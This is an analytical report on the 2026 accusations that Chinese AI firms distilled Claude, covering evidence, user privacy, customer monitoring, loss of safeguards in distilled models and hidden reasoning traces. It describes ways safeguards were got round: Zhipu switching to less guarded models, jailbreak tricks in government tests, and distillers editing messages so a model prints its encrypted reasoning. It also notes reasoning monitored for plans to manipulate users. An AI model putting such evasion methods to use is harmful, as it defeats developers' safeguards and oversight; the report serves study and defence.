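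Outsiders can look up the product plans, staff profiles and release dates. They can also check parts of the case against Xiaomi. Anthropic suspects that Xiaomi offered and then extended a free trial of one of its models so that it could gather developers' sessions for use with Claude. The trial dates are public, but Anthropic has not published its evidence that most of the requests to Claude began as the trial was ending. Outsiders also cannot check Anthropic's count of the exchanges or find out how often its methods identify the wrong customer.

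The claims about how the companies used the answers they collected are even harder to check. Anthropic says that Alibaba used Claude's reasoning to train versions 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 of Qwen. It does not explain how it knows this, though it may have learned it from engineers who used Claude while building the training process. An independent auditor could examine a sample of the logs in confidence, which would resolve much of the doubt without revealing how Anthropic detects distillation. Neither disclosure mentions such an audit.

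The American government offered some corroboration two days before the September disclosure. In a joint advisory, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA described industrial-scale distillation as the core of Chinese companies' development strategy, according to gHale (2026), in *China-based AI Firms Distilling U.S. AI Companies*. The agencies named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu, which trades abroad as Z.ai, and said the campaigns began in late 2024, according to Stan (2026), in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Anthropic named all of these companies except StepFun. It shares its technical evidence with the authorities, so the agencies may have been partly repeating what it told them, but their inclusion of StepFun suggests that they had other sources too.

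In a review published by AsiaOne, Reuters found publicly available evidence in Chinese documents. Besides the Shanghai project, the evidence includes an April 2025 paper in which Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese. They refined and scored the responses, then trained smaller Qwen models on them. In a February 2026 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the food-delivery company Meituan had GPT-4o write plans for coordinating several AI agents, and trained a smaller model to do the same. Other records describe companies that developed software to automate the process and specialist workers who prepared the training material.

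These documents leave little doubt that Chinese developers routinely train on the outputs of American models. They are weaker evidence for the secret campaigns, because the researchers disclosed their methods and the papers that Reuters describes in detail involved OpenAI's models, not Claude. They also do not show that the Chinese government directed the copying. Eight Chinese agencies issued a policy package in January that encourages distillation as a way to spread AI through manufacturing, but Reuters found no written government instruction to companies to distil American models.

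### Replies from China

Alibaba did not respond when Reuters asked about the June letter, and the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, did not get a response either. The newspaper's article, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), instead quoted Tian Feng, a former dean of a research institute at SenseTime, which Anthropic also accused less than three months later. Tian called distillation a widely used way to compress models and accused Anthropic of trying to "kick away the ladder" from competitors.

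The Chinese government gave a fuller answer in July, after American officials had accused Moonshot of distilling American models to make Kimi K3. In the Commerce Ministry's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026), the spokesperson argued that the accusations lacked evidence and legal backing, and that Chinese models appeared too soon after American ones for copying to explain them. The spokesperson also said that many American companies had distilled Chinese models. Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026) reported the ministry's rejection of the American government's accusations alongside the September disclosure.

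The complaint about evidence is reasonable when it concerns the private logs. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that several foreign researchers made the same complaint in the dispute over Kimi K3. The argument from timing is less convincing because, if Anthropic is right about MiniMax, a company can start collecting answers from a new model within a day of its release. The charge of a double standard depends on whether the developer permits distillation. DeepSeek allows others to distil R1, whereas Anthropic forbids rivals to distil Claude and does not sell access in China.

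Chinese officials were more accommodating in private. At talks in Chengdu in July, they defended distillation as a standard technique but said they were open to acting against it when it amounted to intellectual property theft, a US official told Reuters. They made no concrete commitments.

### How much distillation contributes

In February, Anthropic wrote that the Chinese companies' rapid advances "depend in significant part on capabilities extracted from American models". The US official who spoke to Reuters went further and called distillation the main reason the gap had narrowed, while the two people familiar with Chinese developers' work also credited engineering, algorithms, data and model design. None of them offered a measurement of its effect. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) pointed out that neither the agencies nor Anthropic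 had quantified distillation's role in China's wider AI industry.

How much inconvenience the restrictions justify depends on how much distillation has helped Chinese models catch up. If it is the main reason they have caught up, stopping it might restore a large American lead, and that could justify closer checks on honest customers. If it is one of five or six reasons, those customers would face the same checks for much less benefit.

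After the February disclosure, Lambert published the most detailed sceptical analysis, in Interconnects. He accepted that Anthropic had good reason to worry and that distillation can help a great deal with a particular skill, especially one that a company has not yet worked out how to teach its own models. But he did not think distillation was crucial to what the Chinese companies had achieved, partly because another model's answers are hard to use well. They can interact with the rest of the training data in unexpected ways, and researchers have often seen a student model get worse after training on a particular teacher's answers.

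Lambert's other reason is the growing importance of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and is trained to repeat what succeeded. The student must make these attempts itself, so its developer cannot buy them from Anthropic, and generating them takes most of the computing power. A teacher can still write the tasks and grade the attempts. Anthropic accused DeepSeek of using Claude as a grader in February, and accused Xiaomi and Zhipu of similar uses in September. Lambert thought DeepSeek's requests were spread over too many accounts to have guided a live training run. His argument shows that distillation cannot replace reinforcement learning, but a good grader may make reinforcement learning work better.

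Lambert and a former Alibaba engineer who spoke to Reuters both pointed to the shortage of chips to explain why Chinese companies would make such an effort. A company that cannot get enough chips can pay for Claude's answers instead, in effect renting computing power by the request. The engineer added that a team needs to buy the answer to a hard question only once and can then reuse it in training. This makes distillation attractive even to a company with excellent researchers, so heavy use of Claude does not imply that the company's own ideas were poor.

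### Turning exchanges into training data

Lambert also made a rough estimate of how much text the companies had collected. With $N$ exchanges, $k$ tokens in each and a fraction $f$ that the developer keeps for training, the total is

$$T = N \times k \times f$$

He assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange and, in effect, that the companies kept everything ($f = 1$). For comparison he used Olmo 3, an open model he helped to build, whose developers had a set of about 20 billion tokens for the stage in which a model learns from example answers. The table applies his assumption to both of Anthropic's disclosures:

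| Company and disclosure | Exchanges | Tokens | Compared with Olmo 3's set |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, February | 150,000 | 1.5–3.8 billion | 0.08–0.19 times |
| Moonshot, February | 3.4 million | 34–85 billion | 1.7–4.3 times |
| MiniMax, February | 13 million | 130–325 billion | 6.5–16 times |
| DeepSeek, September | 12.1 million | 121–303 billion | 6–15 times |
| Alibaba, September | 151 million | 1.5–3.8 trillion | 76–189 times |

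On these figures, Lambert had good grounds in February to call the effect on DeepSeek's next model negligible. In the September count, DeepSeek had about 80 times as many exchanges in two weeks, which undermines that judgement. He already thought the total for MiniMax and Moonshot, 150 to 400 billion tokens, was enough to improve a model meaningfully.

The estimate depends heavily on its assumptions. Suppose a coding agent makes 50 requests in one session, and each adds 500 tokens of new text. The agent sends the whole session so far with every request, so the last exchange contains 25,000 tokens and the average one contains 12,750, which is within Lambert's range. Only 500 tokens in each exchange are new, so Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would contain about 75 billion new tokens. If the company kept the best tenth, it would have about 7.5 billion tokens, which is less than half of Olmo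 3's set and one five-hundredth of the highest figure in the table.

If Anthropic's counts are right, the companies were doing more than a few experiments, since even the lowest figure for Alibaba is a large amount of training data. The counts do not measure how much the student models improved. The Shanghai group's 10,750 examples from o1 changed a model's manner but did not add to its knowledge. In September, Anthropic wrote that its own research found significant gains from fewer exchanges than the companies collected, but it gave no figures.

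A direct test would be to train the same model twice, once with Claude's answers and once without, and compare the results. The accused companies could do this with their own models but have little reason to publish the outcome. Anthropic could at least publish its own experiments. Until someone publishes such results, the evidence better supports the two people who called distillation one factor than the official who called it the main one. Distillation may well be a large factor in coding and tool use, which the campaigns targeted most. Even Wildeford and Bearman, who want the American government to sanction the companies, concede that the amount of ability transferred is "unclear and disputed" and that Chinese developers make genuine advances of their own.

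### Users' conversations passed to Claude

Some of the text sent to Claude came from the Chinese companies' own customers. Anthropic says that Moonshot forwarded customers' requests to Claude without telling them and presented the replies as coming from its own Kimi model. Anthropic counted almost 300,000 such requests in one ten-day period. It says DeepSeek did the same to some people who used its models through coding tools. Xiaomi's users apparently got answers from Xiaomi's model, but the company saved their conversations and later ran them through Claude to make training data.

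The people affected included an engineer at a large Chinese state-owned company, who pasted in internal code and working passwords for several companies' systems. Another was an IT operator working with data from an agency linked to Russia's defence ministry. Xiaomi's requests contained names, contact details and company data from hundreds of people, in at least a dozen languages. Many of these people had reached Xiaomi through services popular in America and Europe that pass requests on to various companies' models. Anthropic found no sign that any American's data had been exposed.

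If this account is right, Moonshot and DeepSeek misled customers about which model they were using, and all three companies sent customers' private material to a foreign business without asking them. Sending this material is worse than ordinary training on users' conversations, because a customer who accepts one company's privacy terms has not agreed to share passwords with its rival. Anthropic thinks DeepSeek's customers were probably unaware, but says it does not know whether Moonshot notified its own.

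China's internet regulator is investigating DeepSeek and Moonshot over the allegation, according to people cited in The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic*. The investigation alone doesn't prove the allegation, but the regulator can demand records that foreigners will never see, so it may be able to confirm or refute this part of Anthropic's account. It also has its own reasons for concern, because the material included police work and what Anthropic believes was surveillance by someone affiliated with the Chinese army.

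Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, for national-security reasons, and this restriction made another privacy problem worse. People there who want Claude for ordinary work have to go through resellers, some of whom save their customers' conversations and sell them to AI developers. Anthropic acknowledges that attempts to get round its access restrictions created this market. A programmer in Shanghai who only wants help with a website may end up supplying training data to a company like SenseTime.

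### The monitoring that enforcement requires

Anthropic learned about the engineer's passwords and the police work because its staff examined the requests. It did not name the people involved or the DeepSeek researchers it had identified. But the investigations show that a firm can learn a lot about its model's users, including where they work and what they are working on. Anthropic also passes technical evidence to the authorities, so a researcher in China could face consequences much more serious than a closed account.

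A ban on distillation is difficult to enforce without keeping records, linking accounts and looking for patterns across them, because a single request rarely reveals its purpose. The firm therefore has to collect information about all its customers to find the few who break the ban. The biology chapter of Anthropic's September report gives some idea of how far such searches can reach. The company examined 30 days of activity associated with institutions of hostile states and found about 35 research projects, most of which were ordinary civilian science.

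Even an accurate classifier would flag many innocent customers. Suppose a firm has a million accounts, and 24,000 of them are distilling its model. A classifier that flags 95% of those accounts and only 1% of the others would flag 22,800 distillers and 9,760 innocent customers, so about 30% of the flagged accounts would be innocent. Anthropic's real figures could be much better or worse. It says it blocks requests and bans accounts when it is confident they are part of a campaign, but neither disclosure gives a false positive rate.

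Researchers who test models are especially likely to look suspicious. In February, Anthropic listed the signs of distillation as huge volumes of requests in a few areas, repetitive wording and a focus on the abilities most useful for training. A researcher running a large coding benchmark sends Claude thousands of similar programming problems, which closely matches that description. The ban does not cover benchmarks, but Anthropic cannot see what the researcher does with the answers.

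Identity checks could prevent some of these mistakes. Anthropic now sometimes requires users to prove who they are, for example when it sees signs of resale or of use from an unsupported country, and it bans those who fail. Wildeford and Bearman would extend some form of check to API customers generally, especially bulk buyers, much as banks must verify their customers. A university laboratory could then explain its traffic before a classifier misclassified it. But an auditor sometimes needs to be anonymous, because a developer that knows who is testing its model could give that person a better-behaved version. A journalist investigating Anthropic would have a similar reason to stay anonymous.

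## Zhipu's GLM models and whether a distilled copy keeps its teacher's safeguards

Monitoring customers this closely is easier to defend if distillation spreads dangerous abilities as well as commercially valuable ones. Anthropic argues that it does, because a student model acquires its teacher's skills but not its safeguards. Its clearest example is Zhipu, the Beijing company that makes the GLM models. In September 2026, Anthropic accused Zhipu of seeking hacking skills from American models.

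### Zhipu's search for a less guarded teacher

Most of the traffic that Anthropic attributed to Zhipu had little to do with hacking. Zhipu wanted Claude's reasoning as training material and rotated through 273 fraudulent accounts to collect it. In ten days of June, Anthropic counted 770,609 exchanges that passed through a program for cleaning up that reasoning.

Before launching GLM-5.3 in August, Zhipu turned to cybersecurity. It first tried Claude Fable, the most capable model Anthropic sells to the general public, but Fable's safeguards against hacking made the attempt less productive, and Zhipu eventually gave up on it. Its employees then had another American company's top model solve security exercises and used the older Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade the solutions. Anthropic says the employees chose these two models specifically because they thought the safeguards were weaker. It does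 not name the other company, give exact dates or say how many exchanges were involved.

If this account is right, the safeguards protected Fable but did not stop Zhipu, which got help elsewhere, including from another Anthropic model. The benefit of guarding one model depends on how good the less guarded alternatives are.

Zhipu announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. The company warned that it would hold back the weights for two weeks of testing because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. Zhipu reported that GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on it. GLM-5.2, released two months earlier, had scored 24.4%, and Claude Mythos 5 scored 78.0%.

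The timing fits Anthropic's account, since Zhipu made GLM-5.3 entirely by training GLM-5.2 further. But *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, explains that this training also included new exercises that rewarded the model for finding flaws. This kind of reinforcement learning can raise scores without a teacher model. The public evidence does not show how much of the improvement came from American models' answers.

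### How refusals can get lost

The developer of a commercial model usually trains it to refuse harmful requests and also runs separate classifiers that can block a request or an answer. When a rival collects the model's answers to train a student model, the classifiers stay on the developer's servers. The rival sees their decisions only as gaps in its data, so the student cannot acquire this second safeguard.

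Few of the teacher's refusals may reach the student. Suppose a developer sends a teacher 100,000 coding questions and gets back 99,900 answers and 100 refusals. The student trains only on the text the developer collected, which includes no refusals of weapons questions because nobody asked any. The developer then discards responses that fail its tests, including the 100 refusals, since they contain no working code. Even if the developer has no wish to build an unsafe model, the student is left with only the 99,900 examples of doing what the user asked.

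This training can also weaken refusals the student already had. Developers often start from a finished chat model that already has safety training, and teaching it new behavior changes some of the parameters its refusals depend on.

Wei and Shu (2026), in *A Public Theory of Distillation Resistance via Constraint-Coupled Reasoning Architectures*, express the concern as a pair of conditions:

$$\Delta\big(\mathcal{K}(S), \mathcal{K}(T)\big) \text{ is small}, \qquad \Delta\big(\mathcal{G}(S), \mathcal{G}(T)\big) \text{ is not small}$$

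Here $T$ is the teacher, $S$ is the student and $\Delta$ is the difference between them. $\mathcal{K}$ stands for useful abilities, and $\mathcal{G}$ for the properties that keep a model under control, such as consistent refusals. Wei and Shu propose designing models so that a student could not match the teacher's abilities without also matching its stability. They withhold the design details and report no experiments. The Frontier Model Forum also offers no data for its claim that distilled models keep strong coding abilities but learn "little, if any" of their teachers' safety training.

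Some refusals may survive distillation, because a student imitates its teacher's manner, including how it declines requests. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* found that students produced less toxic text as they trained on more of ChatGPT's answers. A developer who wants refusals can also ask the teacher harmful questions and train the student on the replies. Training does not always do much damage to a student's existing safeguards either. The Shanghai group's student, which learned only from o1's mathematics, lost 1.3 points on a combined safety score.

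### Experiments on distilled models

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, tried to pass on a teacher's refusals deliberately. They sent about 28,000 prompts in ten languages, all meant to draw out harmful answers, to OpenAI's o1-mini. They trained three open-weight students on its replies, then tested them on 3,150 other harmful prompts, with GPT-4o as the judge. The teacher gave unsafe answers to 3.1% of the test prompts. The students were less safe than that to begin with, and training moved them further away:

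| Student | Unsafe answers before | Unsafe answers after | Maths accuracy before | Maths accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 12.5% | 13.9% | 70.4% | 62.6% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 5.0% | 21.6% | 60.6% | 53.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 5.7% | 8.3% | 92.1% | 87.5% |

Llama's change was not statistically significant, but the other two students consistently got worse across repeated runs. A shortage of refusals cannot explain this, because more than half of o1-mini's replies were simple refusals. Another third were more nuanced, such as careful discussions of a sensitive subject. When Zhang and colleagues removed the nuanced replies, the damage shrank or even reversed. They suspect that such borderline examples blur the boundary a student learns between what to refuse and what to answer.

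The students also got worse at mathematics, which wasn't part of the training. This suggests that the method damaged them more generally, so the experiment is partly evidence that narrow fine-tuning can do harm. It still shows that a student can become less safe after training on thousands of a safer model's refusals.

Rivals are more likely to train on ordinary tasks, as Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, did. They used the roughly 15,000 instructions that Databricks' employees had written in 2023. Each student learned from a larger model in its own family and, unlike most API customers, had access to the teacher's probabilities. Some students trained on plain text, and others on text with the special markers that chat models use to separate the user's words from their own. The table gives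 the share of harmful requests in a standard test, HarmBench, that succeeded:

| Student | Before | After, plain text | After, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 12.18% | 29.81% | 39.75% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 11.56% | 14.25% | 19.56% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 17.69% | 17.81% | 30.81% |

The instructions were the same in both formats, so the developer's choice of format accounts for nearly all of Qwen's decline. Fine-tuning without a teacher also causes some of the damage. When Budathoki and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen on the Databricks answers alone, in chat format, 31.94% of harmful requests succeeded, slightly more than after distillation. For Llama the figure was 22.50%, lower than after distillation, so using a teacher made matters worse for Llama but not for Qwen.

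Reasoning traces add another difficulty, because a safe answer can follow unsafe reasoning. *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that student models trained on safe answers from DeepSeek's R1 still produced harmful ones. The reasoning they copied sometimes went back and forth on whether to comply with a harmful request, or included dangerous details before a refusal. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) reports that whether a Llama model distilled from R1 refused some requests depended on the first sentence of its reasoning. This may be because the model had learned only to imitate deliberation.

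Some measured losses are small. *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025) compares six students distilled from R1 with the models they were built from. Their average accuracy at identifying risky content fell from 76.17% to 74.00%. The average for R1 and its students together was 73.63%. If these are simple averages, R1 itself scored about 71.4%, slightly below its students' average. R1 had no strong safeguards for its students to lose, so the small decline is a poor guide to what would happen with a heavily guarded teacher such as Claude.

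### Government tests of GLM and Kimi

Academic experiments mostly use small models, but the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested one of Zhipu's largest. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), published in July, found that the model's hacking ability was similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier.

GLM-5.2 had safeguards. It refused most of CAISI's 30 requests with a clearly malicious or unauthorised purpose, even when CAISI added the most effective of 30 publicly known tricks for getting past refusals. But it never refused on ten ExploitBench tasks that involved building attacks without a stated malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did, though less often than the other Chinese models CAISI tested.

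The non-profit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 refused none of its offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test. The wording of the tasks may explain why CAISI found more resistance from GLM-5.2, which seems to respond more to stated bad intentions than to the danger of the task.

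These tests show what someone can get from GLM-5.2, but they cannot show that distillation weakened its safeguards. CAISI ran the American models with their outside filters switched on, as customers use them, and ran GLM-5.2 without any, as people who download it would. Some of the gap therefore reflects the missing filters, which GLM-5.2 would lack even if Zhipu had never used another company's outputs. The dates also make these results weaker evidence against distillation. Zhipu released GLM-5.2 on 16 June, and Anthropic's count for the company covers 17 days in June and July, so much of that material probably arrived too late to affect the model.

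*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a similar weakness in a model from Moonshot, which Anthropic also accused. Kimi K3's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting to build exploits or carry out simulated attacks. Neither assessment compares its model with a version trained without the outputs of American models.

### Safeguards a developer can add

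A student model may be unsafe because distillation removed its refusals, or because its developer never tried to add any. *OpenThoughts* (2025), a project that trained open models on reasoning traces, illustrates both. Its training made Qwen2.5 models more willing to answer harmful requests. But the developers had given one of the resulting models, OpenThinker3-7B, no safety training, and they thought this had probably contributed.

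Developers can repair much of the damage. When the researchers who tested R1's students gave them extra safety training, the students' accuracy at identifying risky content rose from 74.00% to 83.12%, well above that of the models they were built from. *ThinkSafe* (2026) reports that a model can also learn from safe answers it generates itself. This method cut Qwen3-8B's score on a combined measure of harmful behaviour from 19.57% to 4.50%, with little loss of reasoning ability. It worked less well on the smallest of R1's students, whose score fell from 50.24% to 42.20%.

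Zhipu added its own safeguards to GLM-5.3, which it said rejected malicious requests but still supported legitimate defensive testing, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. It also planned to reserve the most sensitive hacking functions for verified users, Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters. Any developer can take these measures, whether or not it distilled its model.

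Publishing the weights limits what those choices can achieve. Monitoring, classifiers and bans all require control over access, as the UK AI Security Institute explains in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, so a developer cannot impose them on everyone who downloads its model. It can still train the model to refuse, but CAISI points out that users can remove refusals. They could do this even to an open-weight model that had inherited all of Claude's refusals.

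The claim that safeguards "do not transfer" is therefore right about outside filters but too absolute about refusals. It also attributes the decisions of the student's developer to distillation. A rival that built an equally capable model from scratch and left out the safety training would create the same danger. Distillation adds to the danger if it lets a careless developer reach that level of ability sooner, so how much distillation contributes matters as much here as in the commercial dispute.

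### Dangerous skills from harmless answers

Anthropic says its own unpublished research found that a distilled model can help someone achieve dangerous capabilities in biology or hacking, "even when the harvested exchanges contain little about those subjects". This is because a student model learns general reasoning from its teacher and can then apply it to any topic it already knows something about.

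This is plausible. The Shanghai group's student model improved at everyday planning after training only on mathematics, though it learned hardly any new facts. A model already trained on a lot of biology might likewise use that knowledge better after learning to check its own work.

But Anthropic's September report does not identify the teacher or the student, or say how many exchanges were used. It also gives no test scores, so it is unclear whether the student went from useless to slightly helpful or came close to the teacher's level. The report mentions no comparison with a student that learned to reason from an open-weight teacher. If both students improved equally, restricting access to Claude would do little to prevent the danger. Anthropic could publish that comparison and how much the student improved without releasing the dangerous answers.

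The finding also complicates Anthropic's account of Zhipu. Fable's safeguards respond to requests about hacking. If ordinary coding and reasoning exchanges can raise a student's hacking ability, a rival could benefit from Fable without triggering those safeguards. The safeguards may have kept the most efficient training material from Zhipu, but blocking dangerous subjects cannot by itself prevent distillation from spreading dangerous skills. This gives Anthropic a safety reason to restrict harmless-looking requests too, and those restrictions are the most likely to affect legitimate users.

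Outside researchers would have trouble checking the claim themselves, since they would need Anthropic's written permission to train a model on Claude's outputs.

### Subliminal learning

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues showed that a student can also pick up its teacher's preferences and habits from data that does not mention them, an effect they called subliminal learning. In one experiment, they gave a model a preference for owls and had it write only sequences of numbers. A student trained on those numbers developed the same preference.

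The effect seems to depend on both models having been developed from the same trained model, called the base model. When their parameters start out the same, adjusting the student to produce numbers more like the teacher's can also make its other behaviour more similar. Models with different origins lack this correspondence, so the effect may not occur.

König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, tested whether damaged safeguards could spread in this way. They found a pattern associated with refusal by comparing a model's internal activity on harmful and harmless prompts. They could then weaken the model's refusals by degrees, without retraining it, by subtracting more or less of that pattern. The weakened model answered up to 1,000 harmless prompts, and they trained a student model from the same family on its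 answers. They trained a control student on the normal model's answers to the same prompts.

They measured how much of the damage reached the student with a ratio:

$$\tau = \frac{s_{\text{weakened}} - s_{\text{normal}}}{t_{\text{weakened}} - t_{\text{normal}}}$$

Here $t$ is the percentage of 100 harmful requests that the teacher answered, in its weakened or normal state, and $s$ is the percentage answered by the student that learned from it. A ratio of 0 means none of the damage passed to the student, and 1 means all of it did. At the strongest setting, the weakened Qwen2.5 teacher answered 92 requests, up from 4 in its normal state. Its student answered 60 and the control student 6, so the ratio was 54/88, or 0.61.

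Llama 2 was more resistant. When its teacher answered 45 of the harmful requests, the student answered only 5, and when the teacher answered 94, the student answered 25. König and colleagues did not test whether an equally strong but random change to the teacher would have a similar effect, so general disruption could account for some of the result. They also used only two fairly small models and one automated judge.

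An auditor who inspected this training data would have found only replies to harmless questions. To notice the risk, the auditor would need to know which model wrote the replies, what condition it was in and whether it shared a base model with the student. Anti-distillation rules make these facts harder to establish, because a developer who used a forbidden teacher has good reason to hide them.

The danger is probably greatest when a company distils its own models, or when a university uses one version of Qwen to train another. If Zhipu distilled Claude, the danger is less likely to explain weaknesses in GLM, because Zhipu and Anthropic developed their base models separately.

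### Using distillation to make models safer

Distillation can also improve safety when developers design it for that purpose. *SafeSteer* (2026) made a teacher model so inclined to refuse that it turned down nearly all of 805 harmless requests. Its student learned the safety behaviour without learning to refuse everything. Developers could use this kind of training to strengthen a model that lost its refusals in earlier distillation.

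Distillation can also help remove dangerous knowledge. Unlearning techniques train a model to stop displaying a skill, but they often leave most of it in the parameters. A little further training can bring the skill back, which is a serious problem for an open-weight model that anyone can retrain. Researchers found in 2025 that unlearning lasts longer if the developer then distils the result into a new model whose parameters start at random. The new model learns from what its teacher displays, so it mostly doesn't acquire the suppressed skill.

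They tried to remove Korean from models that knew English and Korean, and multiplication and division from models that could do arithmetic. The distilled students relearned the missing skill more slowly than models that had only undergone unlearning, and in some cases almost as slowly as a model that had never been trained on the material.

The random starting point was essential. When the researchers took a model that already had the skill and trained it to match one that had never learned it, the two behaved almost identically, but the model that once had the skill relearned it much faster. A rival that starts from a capable model, as Zhipu did with GLM-5.3, would therefore not lose its dangerous knowledge just because its teacher refused to show any.

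The method costs more than unlearning alone because the developer has to train a new model. It also fails if the first step suppresses the skill too weakly, since traces can still reach the student through the teacher's probabilities. It improved a larger model's resistance to relearning in a test of weapons-related knowledge, but the researchers had too little data and computing power to restore all of the model's ordinary abilities. Firms that already distil their flagship models into cheaper versions can try it more easily, because they would be paying for much of the extra training anyway.

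## Hidden reasoning, from OpenAI's o1 to Claude's encrypted thinking

Zhipu wanted Claude's reasoning traces, which Anthropic does not let its customers read. OpenAI and Google hide their models' traces too, and users of all three get a summary at most. The Frontier Model Forum counts distillation from traces among the most urgent forms of distillation, but hiding traces from rivals also hides them from auditors.

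### How the traces disappeared

OpenAI released o1 in September 2024 and showed users only a model-written summary of its reasoning. OpenAI said it had weighed user experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring the full reasoning. It hoped to check the reasoning for signs of trouble, such as a plan to manipulate the user. This works only if the model can write freely, so OpenAI would not train the reasoning to follow content policies or please readers. Because the reasoning lacked that training, OpenAI did not want to show it to users.

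OpenAI acknowledged in its announcement that hiding the reasoning had disadvantages. At first, developers who used o1 through the API got no summary of it, though they paid for the hidden tokens. OpenAI also emailed some users who had asked o1 about its reasoning and threatened to cut off their access. The programmer Simon Willison objected that people who build on a model need to see how it handled a complicated prompt.

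For a few months, competition encouraged AI firms to show more of their models' reasoning. DeepSeek's R1 displayed its traces in full in January 2025, and OpenAI began showing more detailed summaries within weeks. In February, Anthropic made Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning visible as an experiment. Google showed developers Gemini's raw traces until May, when it replaced them with summaries. Developers complained that they could no longer see where a prompt had gone wrong. Anthropic began summarising Claude's longer traces the same month. It said only about 5% were long enough to need this, and offered the full text to developers who applied through its sales team.

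Anthropic has since become stricter. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, a help page for developers, says that the API returns Claude's reasoning as an encrypted "thinking block". The developer cannot read the block but sends it back with the next message so that Claude can continue its reasoning. Any readable version is a summary. OpenAI calls its models' reasoning traces "protected reasoning", and its *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* explains that they can reveal information withheld from the final answer. Google still offers summaries. Customers of all three companies pay for the hidden tokens but cannot check the count.

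OpenAI's public reasons have also shifted. In 2024 it cited competitive advantage, but its *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published in November 2026, presents protecting exact traces as a matter of cyber safety.

### What a summary keeps from a student

Anthropic measured how much a rival loses by training on summaries of a model's reasoning instead of the full traces. It trained student models on the reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 and tested them on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems in which a model must write a fix that passes the project's tests. The student trained on full traces scored 80.4% and the one trained on summaries scored 71.8%, according to the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn.

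In whole problems, that is 402 against 359. A gap of 43 is too large to blame on the choice of problems, though a second training run might give somewhat different scores. What the gap means for a rival depends on how good its model was to begin with. The starting scores in this table are hypothetical:

| Student's score before training | Gain from full traces | Gain from summaries | Share of the gain that summaries still give |
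|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 40.4 points | 31.8 points | 79% |
| 60% | 20.4 points | 11.8 points | 58% |
| 70% | 10.4 points | 1.8 points | 17% |

The summaries would provide most of the benefit for a weak student, but very little for one that could already solve 70% of the problems. A student trained on Claude's answers without any reasoning would also be a useful comparison, since some of the 71.8% may have come from the answers and not from the summaries.

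A rival could also try to close the gap with its own reinforcement learning. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) describes OpenAI's test of a mild version of this. OpenAI trained student models on coding and defensive security work, then gave them a small amount of reinforcement learning. The students trained on exact traces still did better than those trained on summaries. Both firms have an interest in this result, but it is to be expected if the intermediate steps contain information that a summary leaves out.

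Summaries are therefore a partial defence. They make a rival's student model less capable, possibly by enough to matter in a close race, but a student that solves 359 of these problems still programs well. Auditors lose much more, because a student can learn from the general shape of a solution, which a summary preserves, while an auditor may be looking for one sentence in which the model considers cheating. To withhold more from students, a firm would have to remove the summaries too, or rewrite traces so that students learn less from them.

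Distillers can also ask for the reasoning in other ways. In its February disclosure, Anthropic described prompts from DeepSeek that asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step. The result is plausible reasoning that may differ from what Claude actually used, but a student model can learn from either. In the later phase of its campaign, Moonshot tried to extract and reconstruct Claude's real reasoning traces.

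### Preserved thinking

Encryption did not keep the traces secret. Claude needs its earlier reasoning to continue a conversation, so Anthropic's servers have to decrypt each thinking block when the developer sends it back. A distiller who edited the messages before the block could get Claude to print the reasoning as part of an ordinary answer. OpenAI disclosed a similar problem in September 2026, in a campaign that had begun by early July. It found that the operators had manipulated its models into reproducing the protected text, without breaking its encryption or gaining access to stored conversations.

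Anthropic's response, called preserved thinking, checks that each block comes back with the same system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), tools and messages that produced it. If any of these has changed, the API returns an error. Developers can instead tell the API to drop the affected blocks, and Claude then answers without its earlier reasoning. Anthropic warns that dropping blocks can greatly increase the number of tokens Claude writes, and recommends it only as a stopgap.

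A related rule ties each block to the account that created it, or to linked accounts such as those of the same organisation. Coverage varies by model:

| Model | Accounts subject to preserved thinking | Blocks tied to the account |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | All | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 | Created since 31 August 2026 | Yes |
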